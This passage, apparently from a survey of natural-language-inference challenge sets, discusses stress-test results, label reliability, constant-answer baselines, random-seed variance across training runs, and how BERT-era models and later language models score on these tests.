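| RoBERTa: SNLI | 79.9% | 64.6% | 93.2% | 0.36 |
| RoBERTa: ANLI | 78.5% | 68.1% | 92.6% | 0.34 |
| RoBERTa: DNLI | 47.0% | 40.9% | 12.6% | 0.09 |
| RoBERTa: all four sets | 87.7% | 69.1% | 94.7% | 0.42 |

Swapping the sentences helped most on the stress tests, adding 3 points. Liu, Zheng and colleagues think swapping makes the words in premises and hypotheses more alike, so that a word in the hypothesis reveals less about the label. The gain may also come from the new labels. A swapped contradiction is still a contradiction, but a group of larger RoBERTa models trained on all four datasets relabelled the other pairs, so BERT was learning partly from a stronger system's predictions. Human annotators agreed with 84% of the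 labels in a sample of 50 swapped pairs.

All four methods slightly lowered scores on the diagnostic set. The figures are medians of three training runs, so differences of a point or so may be due to chance. The large version of BERT scored 67.3% on the stress tests after ordinary training on MultiNLI, a bigger improvement over the base version than any of the four methods produced.

Most surprisingly, RoBERTa trained on ANLI scored slightly higher on the stress tests, which are altered MultiNLI pairs, than RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI itself. It did so despite scoring 9 points lower on MultiNLI and having far less training data, about 163,000 pairs against 393,000. Training on examples written to defeat a model's shortcuts seems to give some protection against distractions that those examples don't contain. The BiLSTM got less protection of this kind from training on "false is not true".

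DNLI shows that extra data can also be useless by itself. It has no separate label for contradictions, which probably explains the score of 12.6% on a set made up mostly of contradictions. Adding it to the other three training sets did no visible harm. Training on all four gave RoBERTa its best scores on both kinds of challenge set but left its score on the diagnostic set unchanged. Liu, Zheng and colleagues found no strategy that made a model more robust on every set they tried.

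### Explanations in the prompt

Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, tested large language models on several challenge sets, including the stress tests. They put eight solved SNLI examples in the prompt and did no retraining. They wanted to see whether explaining ordinary examples more fully makes a model more robust on unfamiliar ones. This differs from inoculation because the examples contained none of the distractions in the stress tests.

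They compared three kinds of prompt. The plain version gave only the labels, another added an explanation of why each label was correct, and their own method added an argument for every possible label, so the model must argue for "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction" before it chooses. GPT-4o wrote the explanations for the solved examples.

GPT-4o scored 78.3% on the stress tests with plain examples, 81.5% with explanations of the correct label and 82.4% with arguments for all three labels. On ordinary SNLI pairs, it scored 91.0%, 90.0% and 90.3%, so the explanations seem to help with the altered pairs in particular. The evidence is modest, because each score averages four runs on at most 500 pairs, and the stress-test scores varied between runs by 2 to 4 points. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 84.3% on the stress tests with plain examples and a point lower when the prompt explained the correct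 labels.

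## How reliable the tests are

Programs labeled the stress test examples by rule, so some labels may be wrong, and a model can lose marks for a correct answer. Even when the labels are correct, a score is hard to interpret if nearly every example has the same correct label, or if retraining the same model would change the score by several points.

### Do people agree with the labels?

Naik and colleagues published human checks for four of their six tests. For antonyms and numbers, three annotators each judged 100 pairs, and a label counted as confirmed if at least two agreed with it. The Breaking NLI figures instead measure agreement among the crowdworkers who supplied the labels.

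| Test | Who checked it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 3 annotators, 100 pairs | 86% of labels confirmed |
| Numbers | 3 annotators, 100 pairs | 91% of labels confirmed |
| Word overlap | 3 annotators | 91% agreement with the label |
| Length mismatch | 3 annotators | 85% agreement with the label |
| Breaking NLI | 3 crowdworkers per pair | kappa 0.61, estimated human accuracy 94.1% |
| GLUE diagnostic set | 6 researchers, 100 examples | kappa 0.73, human $R_3$ 0.80 |

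The kappa of 0.61 looks poor next to SNLI's 0.67, but the two aren't comparable. Kappa counts only the agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance. On SNLI, with three equally common labels, $P_e$ is about 33%, so a kappa of 0.67 means that two workers agreed about 78% of the time. In the Breaking NLI set, 87% of the pairs are contradictions. Two workers who guessed in those proportions would already agree on about 78% of the pairs, and a kappa of 0.61 then corresponds to an observed agreement of roughly 90%.

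Glockner and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.90 for entailment and 0.61 for contradiction. Since the workers rarely disagreed about which pairs were entailments, most of their disagreements must have been between contradiction and neutral. That choice depends on whether the two sentences describe the same event, as with "Alabama" and "Mississippi".

The antonym labels are wrong for more varied reasons. Naik and colleagues mention wrong guesses about a word's sense, metaphors, sentences about beliefs or possibilities, and conversational text. One of their examples replaces the final "yes" in "They can change the tone of people's voice yes" with "no".

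### How much wrong labels could explain

Suppose every label the annotators rejected is wrong, and the model was marked wrong on each one. Correcting those labels would add 14 points on the antonym test. The bag-of-words model would rise from 6.3% to 20.3%, and five of the six models would still be below the 33% expected from guessing. On the number test, the correction would add 9 points and bring the six models to between 30% and 40%. On the Breaking NLI set, people fall about 6 points short of a perfect score, while the three models that trained on SNLI alone and had no access to WordNet fell 34 to 48 points short. On the GLUE diagnostic set, the human $R_3$ is 0.20 below perfect, and the best of the first models was 0.72 below. As a high estimate, wrong or debatable labels could account for perhaps an eighth to a quarter of the models' shortfalls.

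Human agreement with the labels in the word-overlap and length-mismatch tests should instead be compared with agreement on MultiNLI, the source of those labels, where individual workers matched the gold label only 88.7% of the time. The added text apparently didn't reduce agreement on the word-overlap test, which was 91%. On the length-mismatch test, agreement was 85%, about 4 points lower than on MultiNLI. That difference is over a third of the 10 points that Chen and colleagues' model lost on this test, but only about a seventh of the 26 points that Nie and Bansal's model lost. The agreement figures may not be quite comparable, since the MultiNLI figure describes single workers and the test figures may describe a majority.

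Label errors matter more as models improve. The 86% label accuracy for antonyms comes from 100 sampled pairs, so it has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* reports a model score of 89.1% on that test, which is within the margin. A model with that score may have no real errors left to fix. A score much closer to 100% would be a bad sign, because the model would be matching labels that people reject.

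### What a constant answer would score

| Test | Most common label | Constant-answer baseline | Scores in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | Contradiction | 100% | 6.3% to 36.4% |
| Breaking NLI | Contradiction | 87.4% | 51.9% to 65.6% without WordNet, 83.5% and 85.8% with it |
| GLUE diagnostic set | Entailment | 42% ($R_3$ of 0) | $R_3$ up to 0.28 |
| Numbers | All equal | 33.3% | 21.2% to 31.3% |

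Always answering "contradiction" on Breaking NLI gives an accuracy of $7{,}164 / 8{,}193 = 87.4\%$, which beats both of the systems that use WordNet. The overall score mostly reflects how a system does on contradictions, which outnumber all other examples seven to one, so this result doesn't show that a system with no knowledge of words is better than one with a dictionary.

To show how much the mix matters, the next table separates the synonyms, which should be entailments, from the other 13 categories, which are nearly all contradictions, and gives the two groups equal weight.

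| System | 13 other categories | Synonyms | Published score | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "contradiction" | 98% | 0% | 87.4% | 49% |
| WordNet rule | 88% | 70.5% | 85.8% | 79% |
| KIM | 82% | 92.1% | 83.5% | 87% |
| ESIM | 61% | 99.7% | 65.6% | 81% |

With equal weights, the constant answer falls from first place to last, and KIM rises from third to first. But equal weights can mislead too. ESIM now beats the WordNet rule because of its near-perfect synonym score, which comes largely from the word-overlap bias. No single average is reliable on this set, so readers need the results for each label.

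A low score on a test set with skewed labels is still good evidence of a model's weakness. Training on SNLI and MultiNLI doesn't bias a model against predicting "contradiction", so a low score on a test made up mostly of contradictions means that the model failed to recognize them. A high score is ambiguous because the model may have recognized the contradictions or may simply predict that label too often.

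Always answering "contradiction" scores well on the Breaking NLI set but only 33% on SNLI, so a model that does well on both can't be relying on that strategy. Glockner and colleagues therefore suggest reporting results on their set beside the original SNLI test, and advise against training on their set or using it as the main evaluation. Using both tests could still miss a narrower habit, such as answering "contradiction" whenever a single word has changed, because SNLI may contain few such pairs. The Breaking NLI set can reveal this habit because it includes synonym pairs, in which one word changes but the correct answer isn't "contradiction." The antonym test from Naik and colleagues has no comparable pairs. They also intend their tests to supplement the standard evaluation.

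Balanced labels only prevent a model from scoring well by always giving the same label. The number test is perfectly balanced, but three rules that ignore the numbers still answer most of its items correctly.

### Training the same model again

A training run involves random choices, such as the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. A number called the random seed determines these choices. Researchers usually treat the seed as unimportant, and it mostly is on standard tests.

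McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the random seed. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI's development data, and on average two versions gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. But their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2% on a group of HANS examples that test whether a model labels pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor" as non-entailment.

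In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (2020), Zhou, Nie and colleagues looked for the same effect across many challenge sets and models. They trained each model ten times on SNLI and MultiNLI combined, with a different seed each time. The table gives the standard deviation of the ten scores, in percentage points.

| Model | MultiNLI | Length mismatch | Breaking NLI | Antonyms | Word overlap | Negation | Numbers |
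|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 0.32 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 2.04 | 1.47 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| BERT (base) | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 3.76 |
| BERT (large) | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.01 | 1.71 | 1.55 | 4.20 |
| RoBERTa (large) | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.91 | 1.71 | 2.04 | 5.25 |
| XLNet (large) | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 2.14 | 2.37 | 3.25 | 3.63 |

XLNet is another fine-tuned transformer of the same period. On the number test, the best and worst runs were about 10 points apart. Scores on the length-mismatch test were about as stable as scores on MultiNLI, and so were all the transformers' scores on the misspelling test.

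Some of the variation could simply come from the size of a test, since scores on small sets fluctuate more. To correct for this, Zhou and colleagues compare each set $D$ with MultiNLI's matched half $M$ using

$$\frac{\mathrm{SD}(D)}{\mathrm{SD}(M)}\sqrt{\frac{|D|}{|M|}},$$

which would be about 1 if every prediction varied independently and by a similar amount. For RoBERTa (large) on the number test, it is 27.4. ESIM's ratio on the same test is only 2.8. ESIM scored around 21% in run after run, so it seems to have learned the same wrong habits each time.

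### Benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to which version to keep

Developers usually save several versions of a model during training and keep the one that does best on ordinary held-out data. This makes sense only if scores on different test sets rise and fall together. Zhou and colleagues tracked the scores through each training run and calculated rank correlations between the test sets. The correlations were above 0.95 among SNLI and the two halves of MultiNLI, but low between these and the challenge sets, especially those for word overlap and numbers. Accuracy on the number test could change dramatically from one saved version to the next while accuracy on MultiNLI changed smoothly.

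*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) made a similar comparison between 100 finished versions of BERT (large), produced by pre-training the model five times and fine-tuning each result 20 times. Their MultiNLI scores were all within about a point of each other. The rank correlation between a version's matched MultiNLI score and its score on the matched stress tests was 0.05 for antonyms, 0.08 for word overlap and 0.17 for negation. It was 0.18 for the single number test, 0.33 for length mismatch and 0.40 for misspellings.

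Given these low correlations, using MultiNLI accuracy to pick the best of several near-equal runs is close to picking at random for most of the stress tests. Benchmark accuracy may still be useful for comparing different kinds of model. All 100 versions were almost equally good on MultiNLI, so there was little difference in quality for the stress tests to detect.

In the experiment, versions with the same pre-training also tended to score alike on the stress tests. Most researchers fine-tune one publicly released copy of BERT, so even comparing ten fine-tuning seeds probably understates how much BERT models can vary. The paper concludes that a stress-test result describes one trained model, not an architecture or a training method.

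### Why some scores vary so much

Zhou and colleagues explain the instability with a short piece of algebra. Let $C_i$ be 1 if a trained model gets example $i$ right and 0 if it doesn't. The test set is fixed, and $C_i$ varies because the seed varies. Accuracy is the average of the $C_i$ over all $N$ examples, so its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{Acc}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\left[\sum_{i}\mathrm{Var}(C_i) + 2\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(C_i, C_j)\right].$$

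The first sum measures how much the model's results vary on each example separately, and the second measures whether results on different examples vary together. The first sum has $N$ terms and the second has $N(N-1)/2$, so the second can be much larger even when each covariance is tiny.

To see how tiny, suppose that every example has the same variance $\sigma^2$ and that the average correlation between two examples is $\rho$. The formula becomes

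$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{Acc}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\bigl[1 + (N-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The number test has $N = 7{,}596$. The largest possible variance for a single example is 0.25, when half of the runs get it right. If the examples are independent, the standard deviation of the accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{7{,}596}} \approx 0.6 \text{ points}.$$

If the average correlation is just 0.01, the bracket becomes about 77 and the standard deviation rises to

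$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 76.95}{7{,}596}} \approx 5.0 \text{ points}.$$

The test is then only as reliable as one with about 99 independent examples. Adding examples wouldn't help, because the standard deviation levels off at $\sigma\sqrt{\rho}$ as $N$ grows, which is also 5 points here.

Zhou and colleagues measured both parts for BERT (base). The table gives square roots, in percentage points, so it's the squares that add up.

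| Test | Total | Single examples | Covariances |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (matched) | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Misspelling | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Length mismatch | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Breaking NLI | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Negation | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| Antonyms | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Word overlap | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.88 |
| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| Numbers | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 |

Single examples contribute only a small part of the variance on every test. That part is largest for antonyms, mainly because the set has only 1,561 pairs. On the number test, covariances between examples account for 99% of the variance, and the figures imply an average correlation of about 0.017 between examples.

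Zhou and colleagues attribute the covariances to the way the tests were built. A rule produces thousands of examples with similar words and structure, so when a model's answer to one changes, its answers to the rest tend to change too. In HANS, the strongly correlated examples share a template. On the number test, if a run happens to link "more than" with contradiction, the answers to a large part of the set will change at once. Results were much steadier on sets with more natural text, such as the natural parts of EQUATE.

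Test results seem to be unstable only when the examples resemble each other and the training data doesn't determine how a model should answer them. Generating examples by rule isn't enough to cause instability, because a program also generated the misspelling and length-mismatch tests, and their results are stable. Each pair in those tests still contains a different MultiNLI example, and the transformers mostly handled the changes.

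Research on images supports the second part. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained the same image classifier 60,000 times and found that its errors on ordinary test images were almost independent from run to run. Full independence would have given a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.145 points, and the actual figure was 0.149. Jordan also trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and estimated how much their accuracy varied apart from the chance effects of a finite test set. The standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. Sketches don't come from templates, so a mismatch between training and test data can apparently cause instability without templates, though Jordan doesn't know why.

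There is some evidence of what differs between runs on HANS. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes an earlier finding about McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT versions. The versions that handled word order fairly well and those that treated sentences almost as bags of words lie in separate "basins", regions of low training error with higher error between them. This may explain why answers to a whole family of examples change together from one run to another.

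### Comparing single runs

Most of the 2018 results come from one trained copy of each model. If a score has standard deviation $s$ across seeds, the difference between two runs has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,s$, so two runs of the same model will differ by more than about $2.8s$ one time in twenty. For BERT (base), this threshold is 0.7 points on MultiNLI, 1.1 on the Breaking NLI set, 2.5 on the word overlap test and 10.4 on the numbers test.

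By this standard, GPT and BERT tied on the number test in EQUATE, with 36.4% and 36.9%, while the hand-built Q-REAS did clearly better, with 63.3%. Zhou and colleagues didn't test the sentence encoders that Naik and colleagues used. If those encoders' scores vary about as much as ESIM's, the four models that scored between 11.6% and 15.1% on antonyms can't be ranked, but the model from Balazs and colleagues, which scored 36.4%, did better than those four by more than chance variation would explain. The low score of Nie and Bansal's model on numbers probably reflects a real difference too.

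Random seeds don't explain every large difference in scores. Li and colleagues' copy of ESIM scored about 12 points lower on the Breaking NLI set than Glockner and colleagues' copy. In the ten-seed study, which used more training data, ESIM's standard deviation on that set was 1 point, so the gap more likely comes from a difference in the code or settings. A few points of noise also cannot explain why models that scored over 70% on MultiNLI scored 15% on antonyms.

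Researchers have been slow to stop relying on single runs. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, cite a 2022 review of 85 language-processing papers, which found that more than half used seeds in a risky way and 24 used a single fixed seed. In August 2026, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reran its own training recipe with different seeds and found that the results varied about twice as much as the usual error bar for a 1,000-question test suggested, which meant it had been reporting differences too small for its test to detect.

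### What the seed study recommends

Zhou and colleagues first tried to reduce the instability by using 80% of each challenge set to choose the best saved version of BERT, then testing that version on the other 20%. On the numbers test, this raised average accuracy from 41.1% to 48.2% and lowered the standard deviation from 3.5 to 2.6 points. On the word overlap test, average accuracy also rose, but the standard deviation tripled, from 0.9 to 2.7 points. They concluded that no simple change to the data or the model is likely to remove the instability.

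Their short-term advice is to run a model with several random seeds and report the mean score, the variance, and the variance's two parts: variance on single examples and covariance between examples. The first part shows how stable the model's individual predictions are. If the second is large, the model may be treating many examples alike, perhaps because it relies on a pattern they share. They also advise using challenge sets to study the effects of a change to a model, not as benchmarks for raising scores, because the sets are easy to overfit.

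In the longer term, they want challenge sets with more varied words and sentence structures that still test one thing at a time. *ConjNLI* (Saha, Nie and Bansal, 2020) is roughly this kind of set for "and", "or", "but" and "nor". A program removes, adds or replaces part of a Wikipedia sentence, and two experts then label each pair. The experts reached a kappa of 0.83, and the set contains only the 1,623 pairs on which they agreed. This process takes far more work per example than appending "and true is true", and the set is about a fifth the size of the number test.

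Prompted language models don't need a new training run for each test, but related examples still make their scores less certain than they look. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies nearly the same algebra to the choice of questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for the grouping made the error bar three times as wide. The number test and the GLUE diagnostic set also contain groups of related examples. Miller recommends calculating error bars by group and comparing two models question by question instead of comparing their averages. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, automates the grouped calculation by resampling whole groups of questions. Even this may not be enough for small sets. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the standard formulas when a test has fewer than a few hundred examples. Every narrow category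 of known size in the diagnostic set is that small.

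## The same tests on later models

BERT appeared in October 2018, months after the challenge sets, and researchers soon tested it and its successors on all three. Far stronger models have since replaced the ones in those first studies, so the scores are out of date. They still show which of the 2018 failures disappeared and which remained once models were pre-trained on billions of words of ordinary text.

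### Breaking NLI after pre-training

Chien and Kalita fine-tuned BERT and MT-DNN on MultiNLI. MT-DNN is BERT with an extra round of training on the nine GLUE tasks. Both models come in a base size with 12 layers and a large size with 24.

| Model | NLI training data | MultiNLI (matched) | Breaking NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | SNLI | – | 65.6% |
| ESIM | SNLI + MultiNLI | – | 74.9% |
| KIM | SNLI | – | 83.5% |
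| BERT (base) | MultiNLI | 84.2% | 92.2% |
| BERT (large) | MultiNLI | 85.8% | 94.2% |
| MT-DNN (base) | MultiNLI | 84.2% | 92.9% |
| MT-DNN (large) | MultiNLI | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Always "contradiction" | – | – | 87.4% |
| Human estimate | – | – | 94.1% |

BERT (large) matches the human estimate without any list of word relations. Chien and Kalita took their ESIM and KIM scores from Glockner and colleagues, who had trained those models on SNLI, so the comparison changes both the model and the training data. Some of BERT's lead could come from training on MultiNLI, since adding MultiNLI to SNLI had raised ESIM's score by 9 points, about a third of the gap between ESIM and BERT (large).

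Other evidence suggests that the training data matter less than that. When Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested RoBERTa on the Breaking NLI set merged with the antonym test, it scored 93.2% after training on SNLI and 89.6% after training on MultiNLI. So for a pre-trained model, MultiNLI looks like a worse training set than SNLI. Most of BERT's gain probably comes from pre-training, as Chien and Kalita believe, but training BERT and ESIM on the same pairs would test this directly.

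The published results include only overall accuracy, which is a problem on a set where always answering "contradiction" scores 87.4%. BERT (large) scored 94.2%, or about 7,718 correct answers. The set has 7,164 contradictions, so even if BERT got every one of them right, it must also have got at least 554 of the other 1,029 pairs right. It was therefore not just answering "contradiction" every time, but it could still have missed nearly half of the entailments.

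Doubling the number of layers added about 2 points on this set but far more on HANS. On HANS pairs where the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise and doesn't follow from it, BERT-base scored 54.7% and BERT-large scored 83.4%. Chien and Kalita infer that word meaning is a more basic skill than sentence structure and needs fewer layers. That may be right, but a model that already scores 92% has little room to improve, and HANS scores vary widely between training runs of the same model.

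### The stress tests on BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa

In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020) ran all six stress tests on the large versions of three transformers fine-tuned on MultiNLI. These are the transformers' scores on the matched half, alongside the 2018 scores of Nie and Bansal's encoder.

| Test | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa | Nie and Bansal (2018) |
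|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 86.0% | 89.2% | 90.0% | 74.2% |
| Length mismatch | 83.7% | 87.2% | 87.5% | 48.2% |
| Misspelling | 79.5% | 83.5% | 85.3% | 51.1% |
| Word overlap | 61.2% | 71.0% | 64.3% | 47.2% |
| Negation | 57.3% | 60.0% | 59.0% | 39.5% |
| Antonyms | 64.6% | 74.7% | 63.9% | 15.1% |
| Numbers | 56.8% | 63.9% | 64.9% | 21.2% |

The mismatched scores are mostly close to these, but BERT drops to 56.8% on word overlap, and both BERT and RoBERTa drop to 59.2% on antonyms.

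**Length mismatch** was barely a problem for the transformers. Padding the premise with five tautologies lowered their scores by 2 to 2.5 points, compared with 26 for Nie and Bansal's model. ESIM, which has no pre-training, had also lost only 2.5 points in the inoculation experiments, so pre-training may not explain the improvement. ESIM and the transformers both use attention between the two sentences, which probably helps them find the relevant words among the padding.

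**Misspellings** lowered the transformers' scores by 5 to 6.5 points. Nie and Bansal's model had lost far more, 23 points, but the encoders of Chen's and Balazs's teams had lost about 5 points each in 2018, from lower starting scores than the transformers'.

Scores rose most on **antonyms**. The models no longer did worse than guessing, and *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* later reported nearly 90%. Aspillaga and colleagues had expected RoBERTa to do best because it was pre-trained on more text, but XLNet beat it by almost 11 points. They suggest that XLNet did better because it learns by predicting the words of a sentence in many different orders, whereas BERT and RoBERTa learn by filling in hidden words. Changing the random seed usually produces a smaller difference than this. But the models also differ in several other ways, and every pair in the test is a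 contradiction, so XLNet may just have been more likely to answer "contradiction".

Scores on **Numbers** improved too, but two training runs of one model can differ by 10 points on this test, so the three models can't be ranked. Their overall scores are similar, but their accuracy on each label differs. XLNet labelled 90% of the entailments correctly and RoBERTa 89% of the neutral pairs, and neither reached 74% on its other two labels. The 2025 study of 49 models found that comparing quantities was still hard for some much newer models.

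### The distraction that remained

The transformers still lost 18 to 26 points on the word-overlap test, which adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis, and 29 to 31 points on the negation test, which adds "and false is not true". On the negation test, each transformer lost more points than five of the six encoders of 2018, though the transformers scored higher both with and without the added phrase.

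Nearly all of this drop in accuracy came from entailments that the models labelled "neutral". Aspillaga and colleagues report a rate of "entailment predicted as neutral" on the negation test of 93% for BERT and 91% for XLNet. They don't say what these are percentages of. The figures are too large to be shares of all errors, because MultiNLI doesn't contain enough entailments, but they fit the accuracies well as shares of the entailments. If so, BERT labelled 93% of the entailments "neutral", which accounts for about 33 of its 43 points of error. The remaining 10 points are close to the number expected from its mistakes on unaltered neutral pairs and contradictions.

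BERT and XLNet apparently treated the appended phrase as a claim that the premise doesn't support, which would turn an entailment into a neutral pair. This mistake wouldn't affect contradictions, because adding a claim to a false sentence can't make it true.

For RoBERTa the paper reports the reverse pattern, with neutral pairs predicted as entailments at rates of 85% on negation and 89% on word overlap. This could be a real difference between the models or a mix-up of the "entailment" and "neutral" labels in the error analysis. With the two labels swapped, RoBERTa makes the same kind of mistake as the other two models on both distraction tests and has the same strong label as XLNet on the number test. Such a mix-up wouldn't affect the accuracies in the table.

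Chien and Kalita report noticeably higher stress-test averages of 68.4% for ESIM, 74.3% for BERT (base) and 77.2% for BERT (large), over the antonym test and the four tests that alter MultiNLI pairs. For BERT (large), the plain average of those five tests in the table above is 69.3%, although the two copies of the model were almost equally accurate on MultiNLI. Random seeds usually change these scores by only a point or two, so the studies may have weighted the tests differently or used different settings. More importantly, both studies found that pre-trained models did better than older ones but still lost substantial accuracy on the stress tests.

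### Why one tautology hurts more than five

Unlike the word-overlap test, the length-mismatch test adds the phrase "and true is true" to the premise, and adds it five times. To separate the effects of these two differences, Aspillaga and colleagues added the phrase to either the premise or the hypothesis, between one and five times, and measured XLNet's accuracy each time.

Repetitions in the premise made little difference, however many there were. A single copy in the hypothesis lowered accuracy by nearly 20 points, but each further copy raised it, and with five copies it was almost back to its level on unaltered pairs. BERT and RoBERTa behaved similarly.

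This is hard to explain if low word overlap causes the errors, although that explanation fits the encoders of 2018 fairly well. If a ten-word hypothesis has eight of its words in the premise, and the premise contains none of the added words, one copy of the phrase lowers the overlap from 80% to 8/14, or 57%. Five copies lower it to 8/30, or 27%. If the model answered "neutral" because of low overlap, five copies should have done much more harm than one.

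Aspillaga and colleagues conclude that word overlap is not a strong signal for these models, that the models can still recognize the tautologies, and that they attend more to the hypothesis than to the premise. The first conclusion follows from the result. The second is hard to accept as stated, because a model that recognized a tautology would not lose 18 points because of one. The researchers found nothing unusual in the attention weights.

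A more likely explanation is that a single copy of the tautology resembles the extra details that crowdworkers added to make sentences neutral. Twenty words of one repeated phrase don't resemble anything a worker wrote, and a pre-trained model may treat them as noise. This is a guess, but appending five different tautologies would be an easy way to check it. If repetition is what makes the text harmless, five different ones should still lower accuracy.

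### The GLUE diagnostic set after BERT

By July 2019 the best system's average over the GLUE tasks was 88.4, above the human estimate of 87.1. But *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that the best $R_3$ on the diagnostic set was 0.42, well above the first models' 0.28 and still far below the human 0.80. For a model that predicts each label as often as that label is correct, an $R_3$ of 0.42 corresponds to an accuracy of about 62%.

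Wang and colleagues also plotted the leaderboard systems' scores on selected narrow categories:

- **Double negation** improved as models improved.
- **Restrictivity**, which concerns cases like "all of my homework due today", stayed hard.
- **Disjunction** and **downward monotonicity** went below zero.

A score below zero again suggests that the models follow a wrong rule. For disjunction, the rule is probably the word-overlap bias, since every word of "life is a daring adventure" also occurs in the sentence containing "either a daring adventure or nothing at all". For downward monotonicity, it is probably the shortcut seen in the first models, which took a more general word as a sign of entailment even where the inference goes from general to specific.

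The narrow categories are too small for precise claims, but HANS has a much larger disjunction test. Chien and Kalita tested five models on pairs such as the premise "The actor helped the lawyers, or the managers stopped the author" and the hypothesis that the actor helped the lawyers. Every model got less than 3% of these right. BERT (large) got none right, though it did well on many of HANS's other sentence types. So the result for disjunction, at least, wasn't due to a few odd examples.

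Later systems had little room left to improve on MultiNLI, the main NLI task. *Bag of Tricks for Effective Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the top of the GLUE leaderboard as of 1 January 2022. The nine best systems scored between 91.3% and 92.6% on the matched half of MultiNLI, and five of them beat the human estimate of 92.0%. None beat the human estimate of 92.8% on the mismatched half. The table covers only the nine scored tasks and not the diagnostic set, so we can't tell from it whether these systems still had trouble with disjunction.

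### Why SuperGLUE's diagnostic scores aren't comparable

SuperGLUE, the harder benchmark that followed GLUE, kept the diagnostic examples but merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label, "not entailment". MultiNLI isn't part of SuperGLUE, so the predictions come from a model trained on the RTE data, which has only 2,500 training pairs. The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the two-class form of $R_3$. BERT scored 0.23, and people scored 0.77, with an accuracy of 88%.

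It would be wrong to conclude that BERT's 0.23 is a step back from 0.42, or even from 0.28. The two formulas are the same, but merging labels changes which mistakes count. Two imaginary models make this clear, on 100 examples with the set's usual mix of 42 entailments, 35 neutral pairs and 23 contradictions:

| Imaginary model | $R_3$, three labels | MCC, two labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gets every entailment right, but calls every neutral pair a contradiction and every contradiction neutral | 0.13 | 1.00 |
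| Gets every contradiction right, but tosses a coin between "entailment" and "neutral" for the rest | 0.41 | 0.20 |

Merging labels can greatly raise or lower the score for the same answers, and converting one score into the other requires the individual answers. Training data also matter. BERT's MCC rose from 0.23 to 0.38 when Wang and colleagues trained it on MultiNLI before RTE.

The human scores of 0.80 and 0.77 are similar, but they also come from different procedures. GLUE's score is an average over six NLP researchers. SuperGLUE's is for the majority vote of five crowdworkers on 100 examples, after practice on RTE examples.

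### Whether NLI sets still separate large language models

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged between 78% and 84% on stress tests when Honda and Oka prompted them with eight solved SNLI examples. Newer models have since replaced both, and neither these scores nor the ones from 2019 and 2020 show how a model from late 2026 would do on the same tests.

Two broader studies used other NLI sets. Madaan and colleagues asked whether such sets are still useful for comparing models at all, given that developers had almost stopped reporting them. They tested three sizes of Llama 3.1 and three Mistral models on SNLI, MultiNLI, HANS and two more:

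- **ANLI**, the set written to fool existing models. The study used the third and hardest of its three rounds.
- **αNLI**, which gives two events and asks which of two explanations for them is more plausible.

As a model's answer, the researchers took the multiple-choice option to which it gave the highest probability.

Larger models clearly beat smaller ones on every set except αNLI, where the Llama model with 70 billion parameters matched the one with 405 billion at about 85%. No model scored above 70% on ANLI. Most of the sets could therefore still distinguish between models in 2024, though mainly between models that differ greatly in size.

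These tests are less useful for tracking a small model during training. Madaan and colleagues pre-trained two models from scratch on 2 trillion tokens of text and tested them during training. The 8-billion-parameter model never rose above chance on SNLI, MultiNLI or HANS, while the 70-billion-parameter model improved fairly steadily. They measured this with the rank correlation between a model's scores and the order in which the scores were taken, which is 1 if every score is higher than the one before. On MultiNLI it was 0.77 for the larger model and 0.34 for the smaller, and on SNLI it was 0.64 and 0.05.

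How much further scores can rise depends partly on the labels. The ChaosNLI dataset has 100 fresh human labels for each of about 1,500 MultiNLI examples, and the majority label differed from the official one on 32% of these examples. Switching to the majority labels raised the largest Llama model's accuracy on them from 64.0% to 69.7%, and the 70-billion-parameter model's from 57.7% to 67.5%. The smallest model gained only 1.5 points. These examples are much harder than average, so the 32% doesn't apply to MultiNLI as a whole. Still, some of the strongest models' "errors" are answers that most people would give.

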